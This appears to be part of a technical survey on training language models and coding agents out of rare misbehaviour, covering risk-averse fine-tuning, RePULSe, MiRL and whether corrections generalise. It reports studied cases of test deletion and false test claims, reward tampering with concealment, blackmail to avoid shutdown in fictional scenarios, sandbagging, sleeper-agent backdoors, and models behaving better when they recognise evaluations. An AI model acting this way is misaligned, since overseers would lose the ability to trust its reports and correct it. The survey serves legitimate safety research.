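Pass@k also samples a fixed set of problems many times, so it can miss behaviors that occur only on other kinds of problems. If an agent deletes tests only in one unusual kind of project, raising k from 256 to 8,192 on a benchmark without such a project would not reveal this behavior.

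The checkers in these experiments rarely reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, but a checker for misconduct may miss many cases and reward them. The studies also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them trained only on maths or code, so they provide little evidence about much larger models that have gone through many kinds of training.

Tu and colleagues measured one disposition, the tendency to leave factual questions unanswered. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which reinforcement learning had turned into a reasoning model, left 81. A reward that checks only correctness gives a wrong answer and no answer the same score, so it doesn't penalize abstention specifically. Abstention still became about six times less frequent, though it did not vanish. But these are released models, not a controlled experiment, and abstention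 was common enough to appear in many rollouts. Reinforcement learning may not have been necessary either. Among models with 14 billion parameters, the number of unanswered questions fell from 1,136 to 102 with supervised fine-tuning and to 103 with reinforcement learning.

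## Experiments that seek out rare bad outputs and penalize them

Ordinary reinforcement learning removes a rare behavior slowly because it can penalize the behavior only when the policy samples it. Risk-averse training gives extra weight to the bad outputs that are sampled. Two newer methods make bad outputs more common during training. RePULSe trains a second model to produce them, and MiRL restarts an agent from points where it previously went wrong.

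### Training on the worst outcomes

Standard training maximizes the average reward, so many good outputs can make up for a few terrible ones. Risk-averse training instead maximizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward of the worst fraction f of outcomes. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, rank the B episodes in a batch by their return R and update the policy in the direction

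(1/(fB)) Σ (R_i − R_f) ∇ log π(y_i | x_i)

The sum covers only the worst fraction f of attempts, and R_f is the return at the cutoff. Suppose the coding agent deletes a test in one of 10,000 attempts, and that a deletion earns −1, an honest failure 0 and a repair 1. With f = 1%, the cutoff is 0, because far more than 1% of attempts fail honestly. Honest failures contribute nothing, and dividing by f multiplies each deletion's contribution by 100. This strengthens the correction from each deletion but doesn't make deletions appear more often in the samples.

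The formula also fails if deletion is too common. If the agent deleted tests in 2% of attempts, the cutoff would be −1, every term in the sum would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Chaudhary and colleagues used sentiment and toxicity scores, which rarely tie because they take many values.

Zhao and colleagues point out that this approach wastes most of its samples. With f = 1%, 99 of every 100 rollouts fall outside the tail. A developer who wants to train on the worst 0.01% needs, on average, 10,000 rollouts to get one in the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start by training on the whole batch and gradually reduce the fraction they use, so that the policy first learns what a good output looks like.

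Researchers trained GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. In the plotted GPT-2 results, risk-averse training beat ordinary training, with the largest gains on the most negative prompts. One prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The ordinary model's continuation scored −1.50. The risk-averse model scored +0.69 by continuing "was fantastic and I loved", which contradicts the rest of the review. The reward measured sentiment, so training made the text more positive but less coherent.

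When all the responses in a batch are ranked together, the worst ones come mostly from difficult prompts. This works well for catching an agent that reliably deletes tests on a few tasks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead take the worst fraction f of the responses to each prompt, which works well when the agent has a small chance of deleting tests on every task. Their policy receives f as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it. They show that the error in their gradient estimate shrinks as 1/(BN) + 1/B, for B prompts with N responses each, so more responses per prompt can't make up for too few prompts.

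### Training a second model to misbehave

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, adds a second language model, called the proposal, that learns to produce the outputs the policy should unlearn. For each batch of prompts, training works as follows:

1. The proposal, which can start as a copy of the policy, writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The training code weights each answer by how likely it is under a target distribution, divided by how likely the proposal was to write it. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one for each prompt.
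3. An update moves the proposal closer to the target distribution.
4. The policy writes its own answers and gets an ordinary REINFORCE update. An added loss, with weight α, also lowers the policy's probability of the proposal's answers, in proportion to their weights.

The target distribution is

σ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) e^(−λ r(x, y))

where π is the policy, r the reward and λ a constant that sets how strongly the target favors low rewards. Suppose the policy deletes tests once in 10,000 attempts, the proposal does so half the time, a deletion scores two points below honest conduct, and λ is 5. The factor for a two-point gap is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes deletion 69% of the target. Each deletion the proposal writes then gets a little over twice the weight of each honest answer.

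The target depends on the current policy's probabilities, so it shifts during training. Once the policy has unlearned one kind of bad output, the target puts more weight on others that are still likely. A target based on the frozen starting model did worse in limited tests. Zhao and colleagues also trained the proposal with an objective that penalizes it for missing any part of the target, because a proposal that kept repeating one bad output would be of little use.

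The original method applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the proposal's answers, with their average reward as the baseline. But in a set of bad answers, the least bad one scores above average, so the update made it more likely, and the policy soon learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst. Lowering the probability of all the sampled bad answers avoided this problem.

#### Why this could escape the slowdown

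In the two-action model, the added loss lowers deletion's score relative to the honest score at a rate of 2α(s − p), where s is deletion's share of the target and p is its probability under the policy. This rate is nearly constant as long as deletions dominate the target, so each tenfold reduction in p takes about the same number of steps. With ordinary training, each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many rollouts as the one before.

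The advantage fades once deletion becomes rare enough. In the example above, when the policy deletes tests only once in a million attempts, deletion makes up 2% of the target and the slowdown returns. A larger λ delays this. Zhao and colleagues usually got their best results with λ between 5 and 30. At λ = 5 and a five-point gap in reward, deletion would make up most of the target until its rate was far below one in a billion. In practice, the proposal would probably stop producing deletions long before that.

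#### The test with exact probabilities

Zhao and colleagues first had DistilGPT2, a small language model, complete the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and they counted an output as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could add up the probability of every bad output instead of estimating the total from samples.

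PPO and REINFORCE reduced the total probability of bad outputs quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training and reached a much lower probability, with nearly the same average reward. Toward the end, RePULSe's proposal still generated insults that the policy had largely stopped producing. For example, the proposal wrote "contributor ass" while the policy wrote phrases such as "contributor contributor".

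The curves match the mathematics reasonably well. Zhao and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the probability, and a quantity that shrinks as 1/t looks almost flat on such a plot after its initial drop. The standard methods may therefore still have been making slow progress. But the experiment used one prompt and two-token outputs, a space small enough for the proposal to search easily.

#### Two larger settings

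The other experiments used 20,000 training prompts, a mix of harmful and ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples. RePULSe uses half of its samples for the proposal, so its policy got half as many updates as the policies trained with the other methods.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
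| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward counted as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
| Samples per training run | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |
| Test samples per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The sample counts follow from the number of prompts, answers per prompt and passes over the data. Most rewards lay between −5 and 5 in the smaller setting and between −10 and 10 in the larger one. Zhao and colleagues read outputs to choose thresholds below which nearly all outputs were egregiously bad, so these thresholds missed some milder cases.

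The experiments compared the methods by average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and by the share of bad outputs on new prompts. In the larger setting, RePULSe achieved better combinations of the two than PPO, REINFORCE or REINFORCE with an extra penalty for low rewards. In the smaller setting, it did so only among the configurations with the fewest bad outputs. RePULSe's advantage was clearer when every method got the same number of policy updates.

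The most informative comparison was with a version of RePULSe that used the policy itself as the proposal, instead of a second model to find bad outputs. The target and the added loss were the same. The full method did better, which suggests that the search matters and not just the heavier penalty.

The bad outputs occurred at very roughly one in 10,000 in the smaller setting and three in 1,000 in the larger one. These rates can be inferred from a further comparison, in which Zhao and colleagues looked at the worst 0.01% and 0.3% of outputs, respectively. They chose those fractions so that the rewards resembled those of the outputs below the thresholds. At those rates, each trained model's test would contain about five bad outputs in the smaller setting and 30 in the larger one. The paper begins with the danger of one-in-a-million failures, but its experiments measured failures that were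 at least about a hundred times more common.

RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. For each of ten prompts, Zhao and colleagues used an optimizer to find a ten-token suffix that pushed the model toward a harmful reply, then sampled 1,000 answers. They counted the attack as successful if any answer fell below the threshold. Fewer attacks succeeded against models trained with RePULSe. This test is strict, since an attack succeeds 95% of the time if each answer has just a 0.3% chance of falling below the threshold, but ten prompts are too few to measure the size of the benefit.

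#### Where RePULSe loses its advantage

Zhao and colleagues chose high KL penalties so that training would nearly converge on the hardware they had. With lower penalties, training takes longer to converge, and RePULSe did far worse than ordinary methods given the same number of samples, because those methods made better use of the additional policy updates. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to outperform them if training runs long enough, but have shown this only on the two-token task. Ordinary training may therefore work better in the many reasoning recipes that drop the KL penalty.

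The models were also small and their outputs short. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to get harder with a better starting model, because there are then few bad outputs for the proposal to learn from. A proposal trained alongside a capable model would be dangerous, since it is trained to give harmful answers.

### Restarting an agent where it went wrong

*MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies terminal agents, which solve tasks by running commands in a shell. An episode can include dozens of commands, and a particular mistake may be possible only in a situation that few episodes reach. The method therefore starts rollouts in the middle of old episodes, just before a mistake.

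Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, first attempted each of 2,017 tasks twice. A larger model flagged bad steps and replaced them with better ones so that the attempt could continue and later errors could appear. It flagged 12,746 bad steps, which another model sorted into types. Eight types covered 52.1% of the steps. The most common was "Makes false claims about tests", in which the agent runs a check that doesn't test what the agent claims it does.

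For each of the eight types of misbehavior, Tian and colleagues sampled 80 of the points just before a step that showed it. To restart an episode, they reran its earlier commands in a fresh container, and they kept the 219 of 640 starting points where every output matched the original. The policy then made 16 attempts from each selected point. An attempt earned a reward only if the final tests passed and a judge model found no sign of that type of misbehavior in the five steps after the starting point.

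Tian and colleagues measured four misbehaviors before and after training, each from 20 new starting points with 16 attempts apiece. They compared MiRL with TMax-4B, a published model that began as the same Qwen model and trained on the test outcome alone. The rates they state include these:

| Misbehavior | Judge | Before training | MiRL | TMax-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes false claims about tests | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | 8.1% | 22.5% |
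| Makes false claims about tests | Qwen3.8-27B | 29.8% | 11.7% | 28.4% |
| Retries without fixing the cause | Qwen3.8-27B | 29.7% | Lower | 35.2% |
| Prints a binary file as text | Not specified | 4.1% | About 5% | 21.9% |

The fourth misbehavior, failing to produce a runnable command, fell below 1% with TMax-4B and to a similar level with MiRL. On average, MiRL reduced the four rates by 43% to 57%, depending on the judge. Gemini was also the judge during training, but the rates also fell under a second judge, which makes it less likely that the policy merely learned to score well with Gemini.

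These rates come from points where the model had already made the mistake once, so they are much higher than the rates in ordinary use. Even at those points, the untrained model repeated its false claims only about a quarter of the time.

#### Why the rare misbehavior survived

Printing binary files was the rarest of the four behaviors, and MiRL didn't reduce it. A shortage of sampled cases only partly explains this, because at 4.1% per attempt, about half of all groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one case.

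The reward is another possible explanation. MiRL withholds the reward for passing when an attempt misbehaves, but it doesn't subtract a penalty. Suppose two of 16 attempts pass cleanly, one prints a binary file and 13 fail honestly. The misbehaving attempt earns zero, the same as an honest failure, so both get an advantage of −0.125 and the update doesn't single out the misbehavior. In 42% of MiRL's groups, every attempt earned zero, so the group gave no signal. A separate penalty would distinguish the two kinds of failure, but Tian and colleagues didn't test one.

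Measurement error could also hide a change. A rate of 4.1% in 320 attempts means about 13 cases, so the test could easily miss a reduction of a third.

The rise to 21.9% with TMax-4B is harder to dismiss as noise, though changes at only four or five of the 20 starting points could explain most of it. Tian and colleagues explain how training on outcomes can reinforce misbehavior in general. If an agent skips a check but happens to be right, the episode passes and training rewards the skipped check too. Training may have reinforced printing binary files in the same way, since doing so often doesn't harm the final result. But TMax-4B also trained on many more tasks and rollouts than MiRL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

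Tian and colleagues measured how much each part of their method improved task performance. On a benchmark of 100 terminal tasks, restarting from the selected points added 7.9 percentage points and the judge added another 6.5. They don't report misbehavior rates for partial versions of the method, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in misbehavior came from better starting points and how much from the judge. They also trained only one model, once per method.

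### What penalizing the tail costs on average

Maximizing average return rules out accepting a lower average to make bad outputs rarer. Zhao and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, this tradeoff is unavoidable once training has converged. If the starting model gives bad outputs nonzero probability, so does the policy with the highest return, and lowering that probability further must reduce the return.

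The penalty's effect depends on its weight. Under the formula for the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the starting model, an output that scores five points below the alternatives becomes only 12 times less likely relative to them at a weight of 2, but 72 billion times less likely at a weight of 0.2. The penalty could therefore have preserved many bad outputs in Zhao and colleagues' larger setting. In the smaller setting, such outputs more likely survived because training had not yet removed them, even though the average return had nearly stopped improving.

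The added loss in RePULSe lowers the probability of some answers even when all the proposal's answers to a prompt are acceptable, because the weights for each prompt always add up to one. Zhao and colleagues tried values of α from 0.003 to 1 and usually got the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced the average return too much, and lower ones removed too few bad outputs.

Penalizing rare bad outputs doesn't always noticeably lower average performance, and sometimes improves it. In the two-token task without a KL penalty, average reward hardly differed between methods. Chaudhary and colleagues report that risk-averse training did better than ordinary training over all prompts, not only the worst ones. MiRL scored 51.8% on the 100-task benchmark, against 47.4% for TMax-4B, while using about a third as many rollouts. The mistakes MiRL targeted were also making the agent fail,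 so removing them helped with the main task.

If the checker counts a passing test suite as a success even after the model deletes a test, stopping the deletions would lower the measured score. Liu and colleagues warn that too much caution can make a model less helpful and less varied in uses where mistakes matter little.

### What the search needs to begin with

All of these methods need a score that detects the behavior. If the checker scores a deleted test as a repair, the episode never enters the worst 1%, RePULSe's target gives it almost no weight, and MiRL's tests reward it unless the judge flags it. MiRL's judge is given only five steps, so it would miss a deletion on the sixth. Searching for low scores can also find outputs that the scorer wrongly scores low. On harmless prompts, RePULSe's proposal tended to generate nonsense, which scores low but is not the harm the method is meant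 to prevent.

They also need some initial chance of finding the behavior. MiRL can target only mistakes that appeared in its 4,034 profiling episodes. If an agent deletes tests in one in 10,000 episodes, there is a 67% chance that none of those 4,034 would contain a deletion. A single deletion would not be enough either, because Tian and colleagues kept only types of mistakes that made up at least 1% of the bad steps, or about 127 steps.

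RePULSe can do better when the reward is graded. A mildly rude answer scores lower than a polite one, so the proposal can move toward rudeness and from there toward abuse that the policy almost never produces. A yes-or-no check for a missing test has no intermediate scores to guide the proposal, so a proposal copied from the policy would need about as many samples to produce its first deletion as the policy would. Zhao and colleagues tried a target that included only outputs below a reward threshold and found that it worked worse, partly because it gives no signal until a sample falls below the threshold.

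RePULSe also searches only among answers to the prompts it receives, so it is unlikely to find a behavior that only other prompts bring out. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining it with red-teaming, in which people or programs look for prompts that bring out bad behavior.

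## Experiments on whether correcting sampled cases removes unsampled ones

A developer who penalizes the coding agent for deleting tests in Python projects also wants it to stop deleting tests in Java projects, and in projects unlike anything in training. RePULSe and MiRL search only the prompts and starting points they receive, so they reduce deletion elsewhere only if the correction carries over. The two-action model leaves out this carry-over, and only experiments can measure it.

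Even weak carry-over would change the sample counts a great deal. Suppose the agent deletes a test in one of every 1,000 attempts in each of 100 kinds of project, and the developer wants to cut that to one in 10,000 everywhere. At k = 0.1, a single kind of project needs 90,000 rollouts. Let the strength of carry-over be the drop in the log-odds of deletion in each other kind of project, as a fraction of the drop in the kind where the penalized deletion happened. If the corrections add up, the totals are:

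| Strength of carry-over | Rollouts needed for all 100 kinds | Effect on a further kind that training left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 million | No change |
| 0.01 | 4.5 million | 3 times rarer |
| 0.1 | 830,000 | 8 times rarer |
| 0.5 | 180,000 | Nearly 10 times rarer |
| 1 | 90,000 | 10 times rarer |

The kind of project left out of training benefits so much because corrections in each of the 100 other kinds help it a little. The calculation assumes that every kind influences every other equally. In practice, corrections in Python might help with Java but not with an unusual build system.

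### Why corrections might spread or stay local

The best argument that a correction will spread to unsampled cases is that a network probably doesn't store a separate habit for each kind of project. If the agent deletes tests in Python and Java for the same reason, the same features inside the network are likely to drive both, and an update that weakens them in one language weakens them in the other. Brown, Kirch and colleagues divide the removal of a behavior by reinforcement learning into five stages, the last of which is generalization. They expect a behavior with a single cause to be easier to remove everywhere than one that arises for different reasons in different places.

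The best argument that a correction will affect only the sampled cases is that the reward doesn't favor a broader change. An agent that stops deleting tests only in the sampled projects scores as well in training as one that stops everywhere. The result depends on which behavior is easier for the network to learn, and the narrow one may be easier when safe conduct differs from task to task. For example, deleting a test is wrong when doing so hides a fault but right when the user has asked the agent to remove an obsolete feature.

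*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) supports this second view. It compared models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behavior was considerably harder to generalize to new tasks. The paper attributes this partly to the complex relationship between a task and what counts as doing it safely. The models learned from examples rather than penalties, so the result concerns how hard safe behavior is to learn and doesn't measure how many times an unsafe behavior must be sampled to remove it.

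In an extreme case, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning without the trigger largely failed to remove the behavior. Hubinger and colleagues had deliberately made the behavior depend on the trigger, so the result shows that a disposition can survive training on prompts that don't elicit it, but not that dispositions usually do.

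### Correcting a mild behavior to remove a worse one

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether rewarding milder forms of cheating leads a model to more serious ones. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, beginning with flattery of the user's political views. They then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule, that model's rate was probably below three in 100,000, which would mean the training made tampering at least 45 times more common.

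Retraining the model not to cheat on the early tasks reduced tampering, a rare behavior that the retraining never penalized, but did not eliminate it. The experiment compared the model only before and after retraining, so it doesn't show how many penalized cases of flattery the reduction required, or whether twice as many would have removed the remaining tampering.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, came closer to the coding agent's situation by penalizing violations during on-policy training and then testing the model on other tasks. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on tasks whose instructions stated the rules, but breaking them earned more reward than any permitted plan. In the API task, for example, the agent had a limited number of calls to an outside service and could get more work done by exceeding the limit. Shen trained one version of the model with GRPO on the task reward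 alone. Another version lost a point of reward whenever the episode's record contained a violation.

The table gives the share of attempts with at least one violation. For the first four rows, training used only the API task and an Allocation task, in which the agent spreads a limited budget over several periods. The last column compares the penalized model with the untrained one.

| Test | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty | Reduction in the odds of a violation |
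|---|---|---|---|---|
| API task, one overall allowance | 27% | 75% | 8% | 4.1-fold |
| API task, a separate allowance for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% | 2.8-fold |
| Release task, with evidence rules that change midway | 33% | 47% | 11% | 4.0-fold |
| Release task, with changing evidence rules and permissions | 58% | 55% | 44% | 1.8-fold |
| Allocation, after training only on a software repair task | 63% | 74% | 63% | None |

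The third row is the best evidence for carry-over. The release task required the agent to renew a test report or an approval after the owner changed the rules. That has little to do with counting calls to a service, as the API task required, yet the odds of a violation fell about as much on both tasks. The paper's headline comparison, a rise in safe completion from 53.1% to 89.1%, makes the effect look larger because the baseline is the model trained on task reward alone, and that training had made violations more common. The untrained model completed the task safely 67.2% of the time. The fourth row is weaker evidence because a drop that size would occur by chance about one time in nine.

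The last row is the best evidence against carry-over. After training on the repair task, the penalized model broke no rules there in 48 attempts, but it broke the Allocation rules as often as the untrained model did. Shen reports a protective effect because violations that earned more than any permitted plan fell from 45.2% to 27.4%. The 45.2% is again the rate for the model trained on task reward alone, and the untrained model's rate was 32%. However, there may have been few corrections to carry over, because the untrained model broke the repair task's rules in only one of 48 attempts, which left the penalty little to correct at the start.

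Training on task reward alone also made violations more common in the release task with changing evidence rules, which was not in the training set. Once learned, violations were hard to reverse. When Shen added the penalty to the training of a model that had already learned to break the API limit, the model still broke it in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 when training continued without the penalty. A model trained with the penalty from the start broke the limit in four.

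These experiments used few samples by the standards of large training runs, but the violations were common. One run without the penalty used 2,048 rollouts, eight for each of 256 tasks. At the untrained model's violation rate of 27%, about 92% of groups of eight would contain at least one violation, and in a run of 2,048 rollouts on restricted tasks, roughly one in four would contain a violation at the start of training. The results therefore show how penalizing hundreds of violations can affect related tasks, but not how penalizing two or three can. The worked example's two million rollouts would provide only two or three instances of a behavior that occurs once in a million.

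### When chat training does not reach agents

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded when safety training did not carry over to some situations in its Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Safety training may have accidentally rewarded such behavior, training for other skills may have encouraged it, or safety training may have failed to discourage a tendency left over from pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, including a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines.

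The team concluded that the last cause was largely responsible. Most of the safety training had consisted of chat without tools, and it didn't generalize well enough to an agent that could read and send email. Misconduct was also more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the model were continuing a story about a different AI. Further reinforcement learning reduced misconduct, which the team takes as evidence that training hadn't caused it. However, that experiment used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training for other skills had contributed.

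If this diagnosis is right, more chat rollouts would not have helped, because the behavior was common in situations that training left out. To add such situations, the team generated scenarios similar to the tests, kept only the transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The rates below are averages over three test scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

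| Additional training material | Amount | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with better reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About the same as the larger set |

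About 10,000 examples of the right choice, in situations much like the test, removed only a third of the misconduct. Examples in which the model also explained its choice well removed most of it. The advice set, made up of chats in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked as well as the largest set of scenarios with one twenty-eighth as much text. So training on chat can change how a model behaves as an agent, and the original safety data must have lacked something other than tools. The quality of the answers seems to have mattered most. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document that describes the character Anthropic wants it to have, the misconduct rate was 19%.

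These experiments don't show how many penalized sightings are needed to remove a behavior. The model was imitating good examples, so nothing was penalized, and tokens of text can't be converted into sightings. The results suggest there is no fixed conversion rate, because the same amount of text could remove a third of the misconduct or nearly all of it, depending on the explanation that came with the choice. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but give no figures.

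They also tried to directly change the tendency learned in pretraining, by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories didn't describe the test scenarios, and the training text never showed the model blackmailing anyone and being corrected. The best mixture still reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, so the improvement didn't depend on correcting sampled cases of blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

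One experiment used reinforcement learning throughout. The team added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to harmful requests in ordinary chat, though the model did not need to use the tools. Training on these modified chats reduced misconduct in the agentic tests faster than training on the plain ones. The post's introduction describes the reduction as substantial, but its detailed account describes the improvement as small, though significant. The result fits the calculation above, in which training on many kinds of input helps with a kind left out of training.

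Training on scenarios similar to a test can also make the test a worse guide to behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have thought the two models about equally safe. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since documented four other kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

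### When the model may recognize the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published the most ambitious attempt so far to train out a broad disposition. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, targeted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models to recall and reason about written principles against such conduct before acting. They then measured covert actions in more than 180 environments that differed from the training ones:

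| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tasks is strong evidence that some of the training's effect carried over. But the remaining rate of 0.4%, or one in 250, is still far higher than the rates of behaviors too rare for training to sample. About 750 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one covert action, and a million similar episodes would contain about 4,000. The researchers also found more misconduct when they searched for it deliberately. The result compares only two rates, so it doesn't show how the reduction depends on the number of corrected cases.

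A larger problem is that the models often recognized the tests, writing in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them. Experiments that changed this awareness showed that it reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

A hypothetical case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the coding agent deletes a test in 10% of the episodes it believes are real work, and never in those it recognizes as evaluations of its conduct. If it recognizes 20% of the evaluation episodes, the developer measures a deletion rate of 8%. If training raises recognition to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the agent's conduct in real work hasn't changed. The correction would appear to have spread to every new evaluation environment because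 the agent had become better at recognizing evaluations.

OpenAI's alignment blog discusses a related problem, reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model can look correct throughout training without following the developer's intentions. Penalizing it for deleting tests might teach it to leave tests alone wherever it expects a check, even on unfamiliar tasks, but not where it expects nobody to look. Evaluating the model on unfamiliar tasks would expose this only if the tasks also looked like real work.

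### Restoring abilities that a model hides

Some researchers have deliberately trained an unwanted disposition into a model, so that they know exactly what further training has to remove. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore full performance without the password. The unwanted disposition is underperformance, which appears in nearly every sample when the password is absent, so good answers are rare.

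For programming and mathematics, fine-tuning repeatedly on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. In a toy task, models that had learned to hide ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data as models that learned to hide it later.

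Reinforcement learning without good demonstrations used far more samples. In one method, the model generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64, for a total of 32,000 answers. In another, it generated two answers to each of 1,100 problems in each of 12 rounds, for a total of 26,400. Both methods recovered most of the lost performance on programming tasks, where the locked model still got some answers right. Recovery on mathematics was much poorer when the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at it, and a model that produced random tokens didn't improve at all. Fewer samples might have been enough, but the gap between one demonstration and tens of thousands of samples shows that reinforcement learning can use many of its samples just to find a good output.

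Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on either mathematics or programming helped with both. This worked even when each area had its own password, although the results varied on MMLU. But demonstrations from an area where the model had never learned to underperform did little for the areas where it had. Similarly, rewarding the coding agent on projects where it already leaves the tests alone may do little for the projects where it deletes them.

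Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested the same idea with a larger model and found that carry-over to unsampled cases depends on how selective the disposition is. A red team built several models from existing ones, and a second team tried to identify which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during evaluation. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, and both were based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of computer security challenges.

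| Model | Task in the single demonstration | Task tested | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Graduate-level science questions | Security challenges | 17 points |
| Cedar | Graduate-level science questions | Tic-tac-toe | 41 points |
| Oak | Security challenges | Security challenges | About 35 points |
| Oak | Reasoning questions | Reasoning questions | 7 points |
| Oak | Reasoning questions | Security challenges | None |

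A single demonstration fully restored performance on the demonstrated task in both models. In Cedar, which had a broad disposition to underperform, it usually restored performance on other tasks too, except when the demonstration was a game of tic-tac-toe. In Oak, whose disposition was selective, it restored almost no performance on other tasks.

These gains may overstate how much sandbagging the training removed. Oak gained 35 points, well above the 13 it regained when given its password, so the demonstration did more than undo the sandbagging. The researchers also kept the training stage with the best score, and models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too. Taylor and colleagues note that deliberately locked models may be easier to correct than models that underperform for their own reasons.

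The auditors had no time to train Oak on tasks that involved tools, so they trained it on reasoning and programming questions. When its performance on the security challenges didn't improve, they wrongly concluded that it was harmless. A developer who penalizes and tests an agent on ordinary projects could make the same mistake if the agent deletes tests only in unusual ones.

### What the counts can assume

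None of these studies varied only the number of penalized sightings in one situation and measured the effect in others, so we can't take a single carry-over strength from them for the table at the start of this section. Shen's results alone range from almost complete carry-over to none, with the same model and kind of penalty.

Carry-over can also change when the model's behavior changes. Brown and colleagues found that improvement on one set of questions can stop carrying over to another. Jang and colleagues found that models can be made to avoid exploring what training would reinforce. A developer then can't assume that carry-over measured on an ordinary model still holds, or that the sampled rollouts reflect everything the model can do.

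For the coding agent, it is safer to assume that the sample counts apply separately to each kind of project until there is evidence otherwise. The developer can check this by leaving some kinds of project out of the penalized training and measuring how often the agent deletes tests in them before and after. The agent must already delete tests in those projects before training, or there would be no decrease to measure. If deletion falls as much there as in the other projects, the separate counts overestimated the number of samples needed.

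## Statistical methods for behaviors too rare to count

To check whether a correction has carried over to a new kind of project, a developer has to measure how often the agent deletes tests there before and after training. Measuring that rate takes far more samples than seeing one deletion. In n independent episodes, a behavior with probability p occurs about np times, with a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative error of the measured rate is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 occurrences, or 100/p episodes. If an agent deletes tests once in 10,000 attempts, the developer needs a million episodes, compared with 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one deletion. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a behavior that occurs once in a billion attempts would take 100 billion.

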